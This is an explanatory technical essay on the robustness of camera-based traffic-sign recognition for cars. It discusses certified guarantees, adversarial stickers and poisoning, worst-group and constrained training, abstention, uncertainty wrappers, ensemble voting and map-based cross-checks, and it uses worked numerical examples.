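Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse the network's layers. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the most frequent reading as its answer. *RRISE* (2026) gives the guarantee that follows. If the network gives that reading with probability $p_A$ of more than one half, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change with a combined size below

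$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The combined size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. As nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, the software estimates a confidence bound for it from the noisy copies, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the bound on $p_A$ is 0.99. Then $R$ is about 0.58. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if a change affects all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of about 0.01 in each, or 1% of the brightness range. A sticker that turned 10 × 10 pixels from black to white would have a combined size of about 17, roughly 30 times $R$. The guarantee does not cover such a sticker, which the recogniser might or might not withstand.

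The method is also slow. Researchers have used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and *RRISE* puts the processing time for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 km. Researchers are working on faster approximations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) adds that the guarantees are useful only if the network was trained on noisy images, since an ordinary network's predictions vary too much under noise. Both papers use general image collections, so their results do not give a certified accuracy for traffic signs.

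### Should attacks count towards the ordinary allowance?

An allowed error rate for ordinary driving depends on how often each condition occurs, and there is no reliable figure for attacks. Any guess would probably be so low that attacks hardly affected the average. Suppose 1 sign in a million has been tampered with and the recogniser misreads all of them. This adds 1 misreading per million signs, while an allowance of 1 in 10,000 permits 100. But the attacker chooses which sign to alter. If it stands outside a school on a road with 5,000 cars a day, cars with that recogniser could misread it thousands of times a day with little effect on the average error rate.

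There are still arguments for a common limit. A child hit by a car suffers the same harm whether rain or a vandal caused the misreading. Manufacturers might also neglect a separate security requirement for a function they consider minor. And many alterations to signs are not attacks, such as a football club's sticker on a 30 sign.

Berghoff and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a worst-input score for pixel changes can serve as a general stress test that also covers weather. Their larger network failed on almost every image under the pixel limit but scored at least 93.9% for rotation and uniform changes in brightness. A developer who relied on the pixel test would have rejected this network for a weakness that has little bearing on those conditions.

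BSI describes attacks and difficult driving conditions as two separate challenges. It also describes attacks that no limit on image changes would catch. In a poisoning attack, somebody secretly adds wrongly labelled images with a particular mark, such as a yellow sticky note, to the training data. The trained network reads normal signs correctly and fails only when the mark is present, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the attack. Controlling where the training data come from protects against this better than any allowed error rate.

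It would therefore be better to have two requirements, divided by cause. The allowance for normal driving should include dirt, wear and ordinary stickers, with frequencies taken from surveys of real signs. The EU's accuracy limits currently exclude damaged and vandalised signs. A security requirement should cover deliberate attacks, specifying what the attacker can do and which outcome the car must avoid. Given Wang and colleagues' findings, it should apply to the complete car, not just the classifier.

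For a cruise control that adopts speed limits, such a requirement could read, "No sticker covering up to 10% of a sign shall make the car adopt a limit more than 20 km/h too high." Both numbers are examples. Testers cannot try every sticker, so the requirement would also have to specify how many signs to test, which known attacks to include and how long to search for new ones.

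## Does maximising average accuracy weaken the worst case, and what can be done about it?

Maximising average accuracy can weaken the worst case. Suppose a carmaker has tested two recognisers in clear weather and in rain, and wants to use one of them in a country where 10% of driving is in rain.

| Recogniser (all figures invented) | Clear weather | Rain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 79% | 97.0% |
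| B | 97.5% | 91% | 96.85% |

A has the higher average accuracy, but only B meets a minimum of 90% accuracy in rain. Out of 10,000 signs, A misreads 300 and B misreads 315. In rain, A misreads 210 signs and B misreads 90.

The ranking also depends on the climate. If a share $r$ of driving is in rain, the averages are equal when

$$99 - 20r = 97.5 - 6.5r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \frac{1.5}{13.5} \approx 11.1\%$$

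Recogniser A has the higher average accuracy in drier places and B in wetter ones, although neither recogniser has changed. B is probably the safer choice even at 10%. If the same share of misreadings is dangerous in clear weather and in rain, and drivers fail to correct 1 in 100 of the dangerous ones in clear weather and 1 in 20 in rain, A's errors do about 1.7 times as much harm as B's.

A recogniser that scored 99% in clear weather and 91% in rain would beat both, so the carmaker would have no trade-off to make. Whether developers can build such a recogniser depends partly on how they train it.

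### Three goals for training

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct sign a high probability. Developers train on loss because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves accuracy exactly the same, so accuracy doesn't show which direction is better. Write $\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$ for the loss on image $x_i$ with true sign $y_i$ and parameters $\theta$. The usual goal is the lowest average loss:

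$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Developers can instead divide the images into groups $g$, such as kinds of weather or types of sign, and aim for the lowest loss on the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i\,\text{in}\,g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that this is the same as preparing for the worst possible mixture of the groups, so the developer does not need to know how often each condition, such as rain, occurs.

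For attacks, the aim is the lowest loss under the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The standard method for this is adversarial training. At each step, the software attacks the current network, for example with the PGD attack from the BSI audit, and then trains the network on the altered images. This takes much more computing time because every update needs new attacks. The formula still averages over the signs, so a network can reach a low loss while failing on a rare sign type.

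### How training on the worst group works

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical way to train on the worst group. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and changes the weights during training:

1. All groups start with the same weight.
2. The algorithm draws a training image from one group and computes the loss.
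3. It multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that image, taking a larger step if the group has a larger weight, and returns to step 2.

Suppose there are two groups, the loss is 0.1 in clear weather and 0.9 in rain, and the factor is $e^{0.5 \times \text{loss}}$. After one image from each group, the weight of rain rises from 50% to 60%. The weight keeps rising until the network does about as well in rain as in clear weather. The method added less than 5% to the training time.

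The algorithm failed at first, because a large network can memorise its training images. In one test, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the training data appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Standard training reached 100% accuracy on those 56 images but only 60% on new images of the same kind. Once the network has memorised the images in every group, the training loss on the worst group is close to zero, and the algorithm has almost nothing left to improve.

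Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. With a strong penalty, worst-group training reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of birds, compared with 21.3% for standard training. Even then, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, they added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The smaller the group, the more this raises its loss. The change raised the worst group's accuracy to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

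They also compared their method with a simpler one that shows the network images from every group equally often. Each cell gives the average accuracy followed by the accuracy on the worst group:

| Task | Standard training | Equal share for each group | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
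| Whether two sentences agree | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points. The gain for traffic signs could be much smaller. The tests behind these figures all contain a misleading shortcut, such as the water behind the birds, that a network can learn to ignore. Rain mostly hides parts of the sign, and no training method can recover a digit that the camera did not capture.

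The method also needs a group label for every training image. Combining 43 sign types with five kinds of weather would make 215 groups. The GTSRB training images show about 1,300 physical signs, or six per group even if they were spread evenly. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several such methods with little data and very small groups. They found that the need for group labels hindered many of the methods, and that developers could not tune the methods reliably because the validation data contained too few images from the small groups. A carmaker could label the weather automatically from wiper and headlight use, but it would still have to collect enough images of rare signs in bad weather.

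### Evidence that the trade-off is real

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that average and worst-input accuracy can conflict. In their example, a classifier chooses between two labels. One feature of the input points to the correct label 95% of the time, and an attacker can't easily change it. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label, but together they identify it more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of these weak features slightly can make them all point to the wrong label.

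A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. To do better on ordinary inputs, it has to rely on the faint features. If its ordinary error rate is $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,e = 19e$$

so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% under attack. More training data does not help, because the conflict lies in the features themselves. The proof doesn't show that traffic signs are like this. People can read a 30 sign from the shape of its digits, so a strong feature that is almost always right does exist.

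Experiments on real images have found the same tension. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Smaller changes to an image were generally enough to make the more accurate networks fail. On the fitted curve for one attack, the change per pixel needed to fool a network is about 65% smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%.

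In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still describe lower accuracy on unaltered images as a common drawback of adversarial training. They trace part of it to images that the network only just classifies correctly. Attacking these images at full strength during training lowered the network's ordinary accuracy and hardly improved its robustness. Their method uses weaker attacks on such images, and it improved the balance between accuracy and robustness on three general image collections.

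Protecting against one worst case can also worsen another. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites research in which adversarial training increased the differences in accuracy between classes. A recogniser trained to withstand pixel changes could therefore become less accurate on its weakest sign type. Developers should measure worst-class accuracy again after such training.

### Evidence that both can improve

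Average and worst-case accuracy trade off against each other only when a recogniser is already about as good as its data and design allow, and many are not. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, for example, CLIP beat ResNet-50 on average, on small images and on rare signs. Before the researchers trained it on signs, CLIP had learned from a very large collection of captioned images, which probably helped most with the sign types that had few examples.

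Captions can also help a small network. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) had a language model describe each sign, for example as "White sign, red border, number 50". They then trained ordinary networks so that the internal representation of each image was close to the description of the correct sign. The car does not need the descriptions while driving, so the method adds no computing time.

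On GTSRB, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 96.0% to 99.99% on unaltered images, from 61.4% to 73.9% on images with harmful shadows, and from 50.4% to 54.8% on images with harmful stickers. The method improved accuracy under all three kinds of attack for four networks on two datasets, while each of nine other defences lowered accuracy in at least one test. One of them, which randomly resizes the image, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images by 22 percentage points.

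These results need to be replicated. The ResNet-18 started at 96% accuracy, which is low for GTSRB, so part of the gain could come from fixing a poorly trained network. All four networks ended at 99.99%, which is remarkably high and uniform. The comparison did not include adversarial training, and the researchers designed the attacks against other networks, so an attacker with access to the improved one might do more damage. They also photographed a real 35 mph sign with two printed strips on it. Four standard networks read it correctly in 6 of 16 attempts and the improved ones in 12, but all 16 attempts used the same sign.

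More varied data is a simpler remedy. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) reports that a network trained on GTSRB recognised 99.9% of GTSRB's test images correctly but only 77.1% of another collection's. It also introduced 105,500 computer-generated images, 500 for each of 211 German sign types. Networks trained on these images scored above 80% on both collections and on the generated images. Generated images can make rare signs as common as ordinary ones in the training data, though they may lack the dirt and damage of real signs.

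Developers can also generate training images for conditions missing from their data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports a test on the ten largest GTSRB classes, where ordinary networks read only about half of the signs correctly after a change in brightness. A second network learned how signs look in dark and bright images and produced new versions for training, which improved accuracy by 10 to 20%. Despite this large gain, accuracy would still fall short of a 90% limit.

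Using more training data or a larger network makes image recognition more robust, but only slowly. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image networks with random noise, covered image areas and other disturbances. Ten times more training data reduced the success rate of these disturbances by 3.2% on average, and a network ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. At that rate, even a thousand times more data would reduce it by less than 10%. Some networks trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on far more data.

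For weather and rare signs, developers should collect or generate the missing images before accepting a lower average. The conflict between average and worst-case accuracy is harder to avoid for deliberate pixel changes. None of these sign experiments compared standard and worst-group training in real rain, so the figure of 1.5 percentage points for B's loss in clear weather could be too high or too low.

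### Maximising the average within a limit

Training on the worst group can raise its accuracy beyond what is required while lowering accuracy elsewhere. Suppose a third recogniser, C, reads 95% of signs correctly in clear weather and 93% in rain. C has the best worst-condition accuracy of the three, but its average is only 94.8%. If the requirement is 90% in rain, B already meets it with 91%, and C is more than two points less accurate than B in clear weather.

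A developer can avoid this by treating the requirement as a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{average}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_g(\theta) \le b_g \ \text{ for every group } g$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $b_g$ is its limit. Of the three invented recognisers, A is the best choice by average accuracy alone, C by worst-group accuracy, and B when accuracy must be at least 90% in each kind of weather.

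The usual way to train under a constraint is to add a penalty for each group:

$$L_{\text{average}}(\theta) + \sum_g \lambda_g\,\bigl(L_g(\theta) - b_g\bigr), \qquad \lambda_g \ge 0$$

During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda_g$ while group $g$ is above its limit and lowers it towards zero once the group is below it. Rain images, for example, get extra weight only until the network meets the rain limit. The limits can differ between groups, so a manufacturer could set a stricter one for 30 km/h signs than for "end of all limits" signs.

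The constraint applies to the loss on training images, but the requirement covers errors on the road, so a developer has to set a stricter limit in training and check the result on signs that were not in the training data. Training may also fail to produce a network that meets every limit. The manufacturer can then restrict the function to the conditions in which the network does meet them.

Research on place recognition, in which software identifies a location from a photograph, shows how much the training method matters when the loss on unaltered images is limited. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) examines how robust a network can become if that loss is at most 5 percentage points. Within this limit, the paper's method reached scores of 47.3 and 55.3 under attack for two networks, while ordinary adversarial training had no usable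 result. Ordinary adversarial training overtook the new method only after losing 13 to 14 points on unaltered images.

### Letting the recogniser abstain

A recogniser can also avoid errors by abstaining, which means reporting that it is unsure. In the simplest version, it names a sign only if its confidence $p_i$ is at least a threshold $t$. Raising the threshold lowers both the share of signs answered and, usually, the error rate among the answers:

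$$\text{share answered} = \frac{\text{signs with } p_i \ge t}{\text{all signs}} \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{\text{misread signs with } p_i \ge t}{\text{signs with } p_i \ge t}$$

Plotting one against the other gives a curve from which the manufacturer can choose a point. The next table gives four points on an invented curve for recogniser A, with 9,000 signs in clear weather and 1,000 in rain:

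| Threshold | Signs answered | Error rate | Rain signs answered | Error rate in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.0% | 100% | 21.0% |
| 0.80 | 95% | 1.4% | 70% | 12.9% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.6% | 50% | 7.0% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.2% | 30% | 3.0% |

With a threshold of 0.95, the recogniser gives no reading for a tenth of all signs, and its error rate falls to a fifth of what it was. It would also meet a maximum error rate of 10% in rain, but only by giving no reading for half of the signs. The driver would see a wrong speed limit after 35 of the 1,000 signs in rain instead of 210, and the correct one after 465 instead of 790. This is probably an improvement if the car uses the reading for cruise control, but a driver who relies on the display may prefer the recogniser that gives readings more often.

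A requirement therefore has to set, for each condition, a maximum error rate and a minimum share of signs that the recogniser answers. It should also specify what the car does when the recogniser abstains, because leaving the old speed limit on the display would mislead the driver just as a missed sign does.

Rejecting readings below a single confidence threshold can also help the worst group less than the others. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) cites earlier research in which abstention increased the accuracy gaps between groups. This can happen if a network is confident but wrong in one group, because raising the threshold then removes mostly correct readings from that group.

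Their own experiments concern a related method that returns a set of possible answers, such as "30 or 80", and aims to include the right one 90% of the time. In one test on bird images with a single threshold, the sets contained the right answer for 89% of all images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap without retraining. The choice of training method changed the worst group's result by up to 35.8 percentage points with a single threshold but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

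A carmaker could apply this by using one threshold in dry weather and another when the rain sensor detects rain. However, the sets for difficult groups may then contain more answers. A dashboard can't usefully show "30 or 80", so the car would have to treat such a set as an abstention. Separate thresholds make the recogniser's output reflect its uncertainty in rain more accurately, but they don't improve its ability to read signs.

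A classifier that abstains when uncertain can give hardly any answers if it has little training data. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) calculated guaranteed bounds for ten images, one from each of ten GTSRB sign types. After 1,000 training images, the bounds justified trusting the classifier on at most one of them. After 10,000, it could confidently identify two more.

### Uncertainty wrappers

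A network's own confidence is often a poor estimate of how often it is right. The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) therefore developed the uncertainty wrapper, a program outside the network that estimates the probability of an error. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls the estimate "dependable" if it is a justified upper bound on that probability at a chosen confidence level.

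Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper on traffic signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They took GTSRB's image series, in which a car approaches a sign, and added nine problems, including rain, darkness, dirt and a steamed-up lens. They based the combinations of these problems on German weather records and road locations.

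The wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether there is heavy rain, to sort images into groups with similar error rates. For each group, it counts the network's errors on separate images and calculates a bound on the error rate that holds with 99.9% confidence. The new version also uses information from earlier frames of the same sign: how many agree with the current majority, how certain those readings were, how many frames there are and how many different answers the network has given.

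Voting over the frames reduced the network's error rate from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth frame. These rates apply when the recogniser always answers. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.72%, so the recogniser could achieve this rate by abstaining in the rest.

The remaining third must contain nearly all the errors. If the bound holds, the error rate there is at least

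$$\frac{5.57\% - 0.659 \times 0.72\%}{0.341} \approx 15\%$$

A car that abstained in all these cases would give the driver no reading a third of the time. The real loss could be smaller, because the cases include early frames in which the sign is still tiny. A car that abstains on the second frame may be able to give a reading by the eighth.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the images used to calculate the bounds showed only 392 physical signs, each with 28 different sets of disturbances. If each sign counts once, even reading all 392 correctly would establish with 99.9% confidence only that the error rate was below 1.7%. The altered copies do add information about weather, so the appropriate figure lies between 0.72% and a value above 1.7%.

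The experiment also confirms that errors in successive frames are not independent. When Groß and colleagues multiplied the frames' uncertainties as if the errors were independent, the estimates were far too confident. The wrapper avoids this overconfidence by measuring how often the combined answer was wrong.

### Voting among recognisers

Using several different networks should help if they make different mistakes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* combines three networks: AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. The best version multiplies each network's probabilities by its safety-based weight, adds the results for each sign, and chooses the sign with the highest total.

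The weights come from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the causes and consequences of each. This one lists eight failures, including a wrong sign, no output, a delayed answer, broken hardware and a blocked camera. An FMEA normally rates each failure by its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it in time. Gao, Wen and Machida left out detection because the system works in real time. That makes sense for a self-driving car, but in driver assistance it ignores the chance that the driver might notice the error.

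The results should be compared with those of the best single network, on the same 6,315 images:

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Simple majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Weighted probabilities | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

Weighting the probabilities avoided 6 of the 17 severe errors, but on a second random half of the test set it avoided only 2 of 16. The simple majority vote was less accurate than the best network, since two weaker networks can outvote a stronger one. In a weighted vote that counts only each network's final answer, the other two networks could never outvote EfficientNetB0, because it had a weight of 57%.

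The networks also share many errors. The majority vote was wrong on about 134 of the 6,315 images, and each of those errors required at least two of the three networks to be wrong. If the networks' mistakes were independent, at least two would be wrong on only about 19 images. The overlap is unsurprising, because all three networks learned from the same images and were tested on the same blurred or overexposed signs.

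Voting helped more against attacks. Under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.03, EfficientNetB0 alone classified 55.5% of the images correctly and made 118 severe errors, while the weighted vote classified 62.2% correctly and made 48. The vote still misclassified more than a third of the images. It also needs enough computing power to run three networks on every sign, and it can't help with failures such as a blocked camera, which leave all three without a usable image.

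### Maps and impossible limits

A map is a more independent second source than another network, because rain does not affect it. Hawkins and colleagues note that adding redundant components that do not use machine learning may reduce what developers have to prove about the network. However, road tests score the camera and map together, so their results do not show how much the map contributes.

An invented example gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose the camera is wrong at 3% of signs and the map at 4%, their errors are independent, and a quarter of their joint errors happen to give the same wrong number. If the car shows a limit only when both agree, it is wrong at

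$$0.03 \times 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.03\%$$

of signs, a hundredth of the camera's error rate. The cost is that the car shows no limit at about 7% of signs. In rain, where recogniser A misreads 21%, the error rate would be 0.21% and the car would show no limit at 24% of signs.

Even rare errors shared by both sources can eliminate this gain. Bargeton and colleagues encountered an exit lane where both sources gave the limit for the wrong road. If this happens at 1 sign in 200, the error rate is at least 0.5%, about 17 times the calculated figure. Multiplying the sources' separate error rates does not account for such errors, so a manufacturer has to search for situations in which both sources are wrong.

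The map is also least useful for some of the most important signs. At new roadworks, a car that requires the camera and map to agree shows nothing, and a car that gives the map priority shows a limit that is too high. Always choosing the lower limit would avoid this, but if the camera then reads a 30 sign on a side road while the car is on a motorway, cruise control might brake hard in front of other traffic.

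The simplest remedy is the filter Thatcham recommended, which rejects speed limits that do not exist in the country. The system then has to give no reading or use its next most probable one, which may also be wrong.

The filter doesn't catch a 30 misread as an 80 in Germany, because both limits exist there. All the speed limits in GTSRB are real German limits, so a classifier trained only on those signs would never trigger the filter. A stricter filter could use the type of road and reject an 80 on a residential street. It would catch more dangerous errors, but it would also reject some correct readings on unusual roads, and it would fail whenever the map placed the car on the wrong road.
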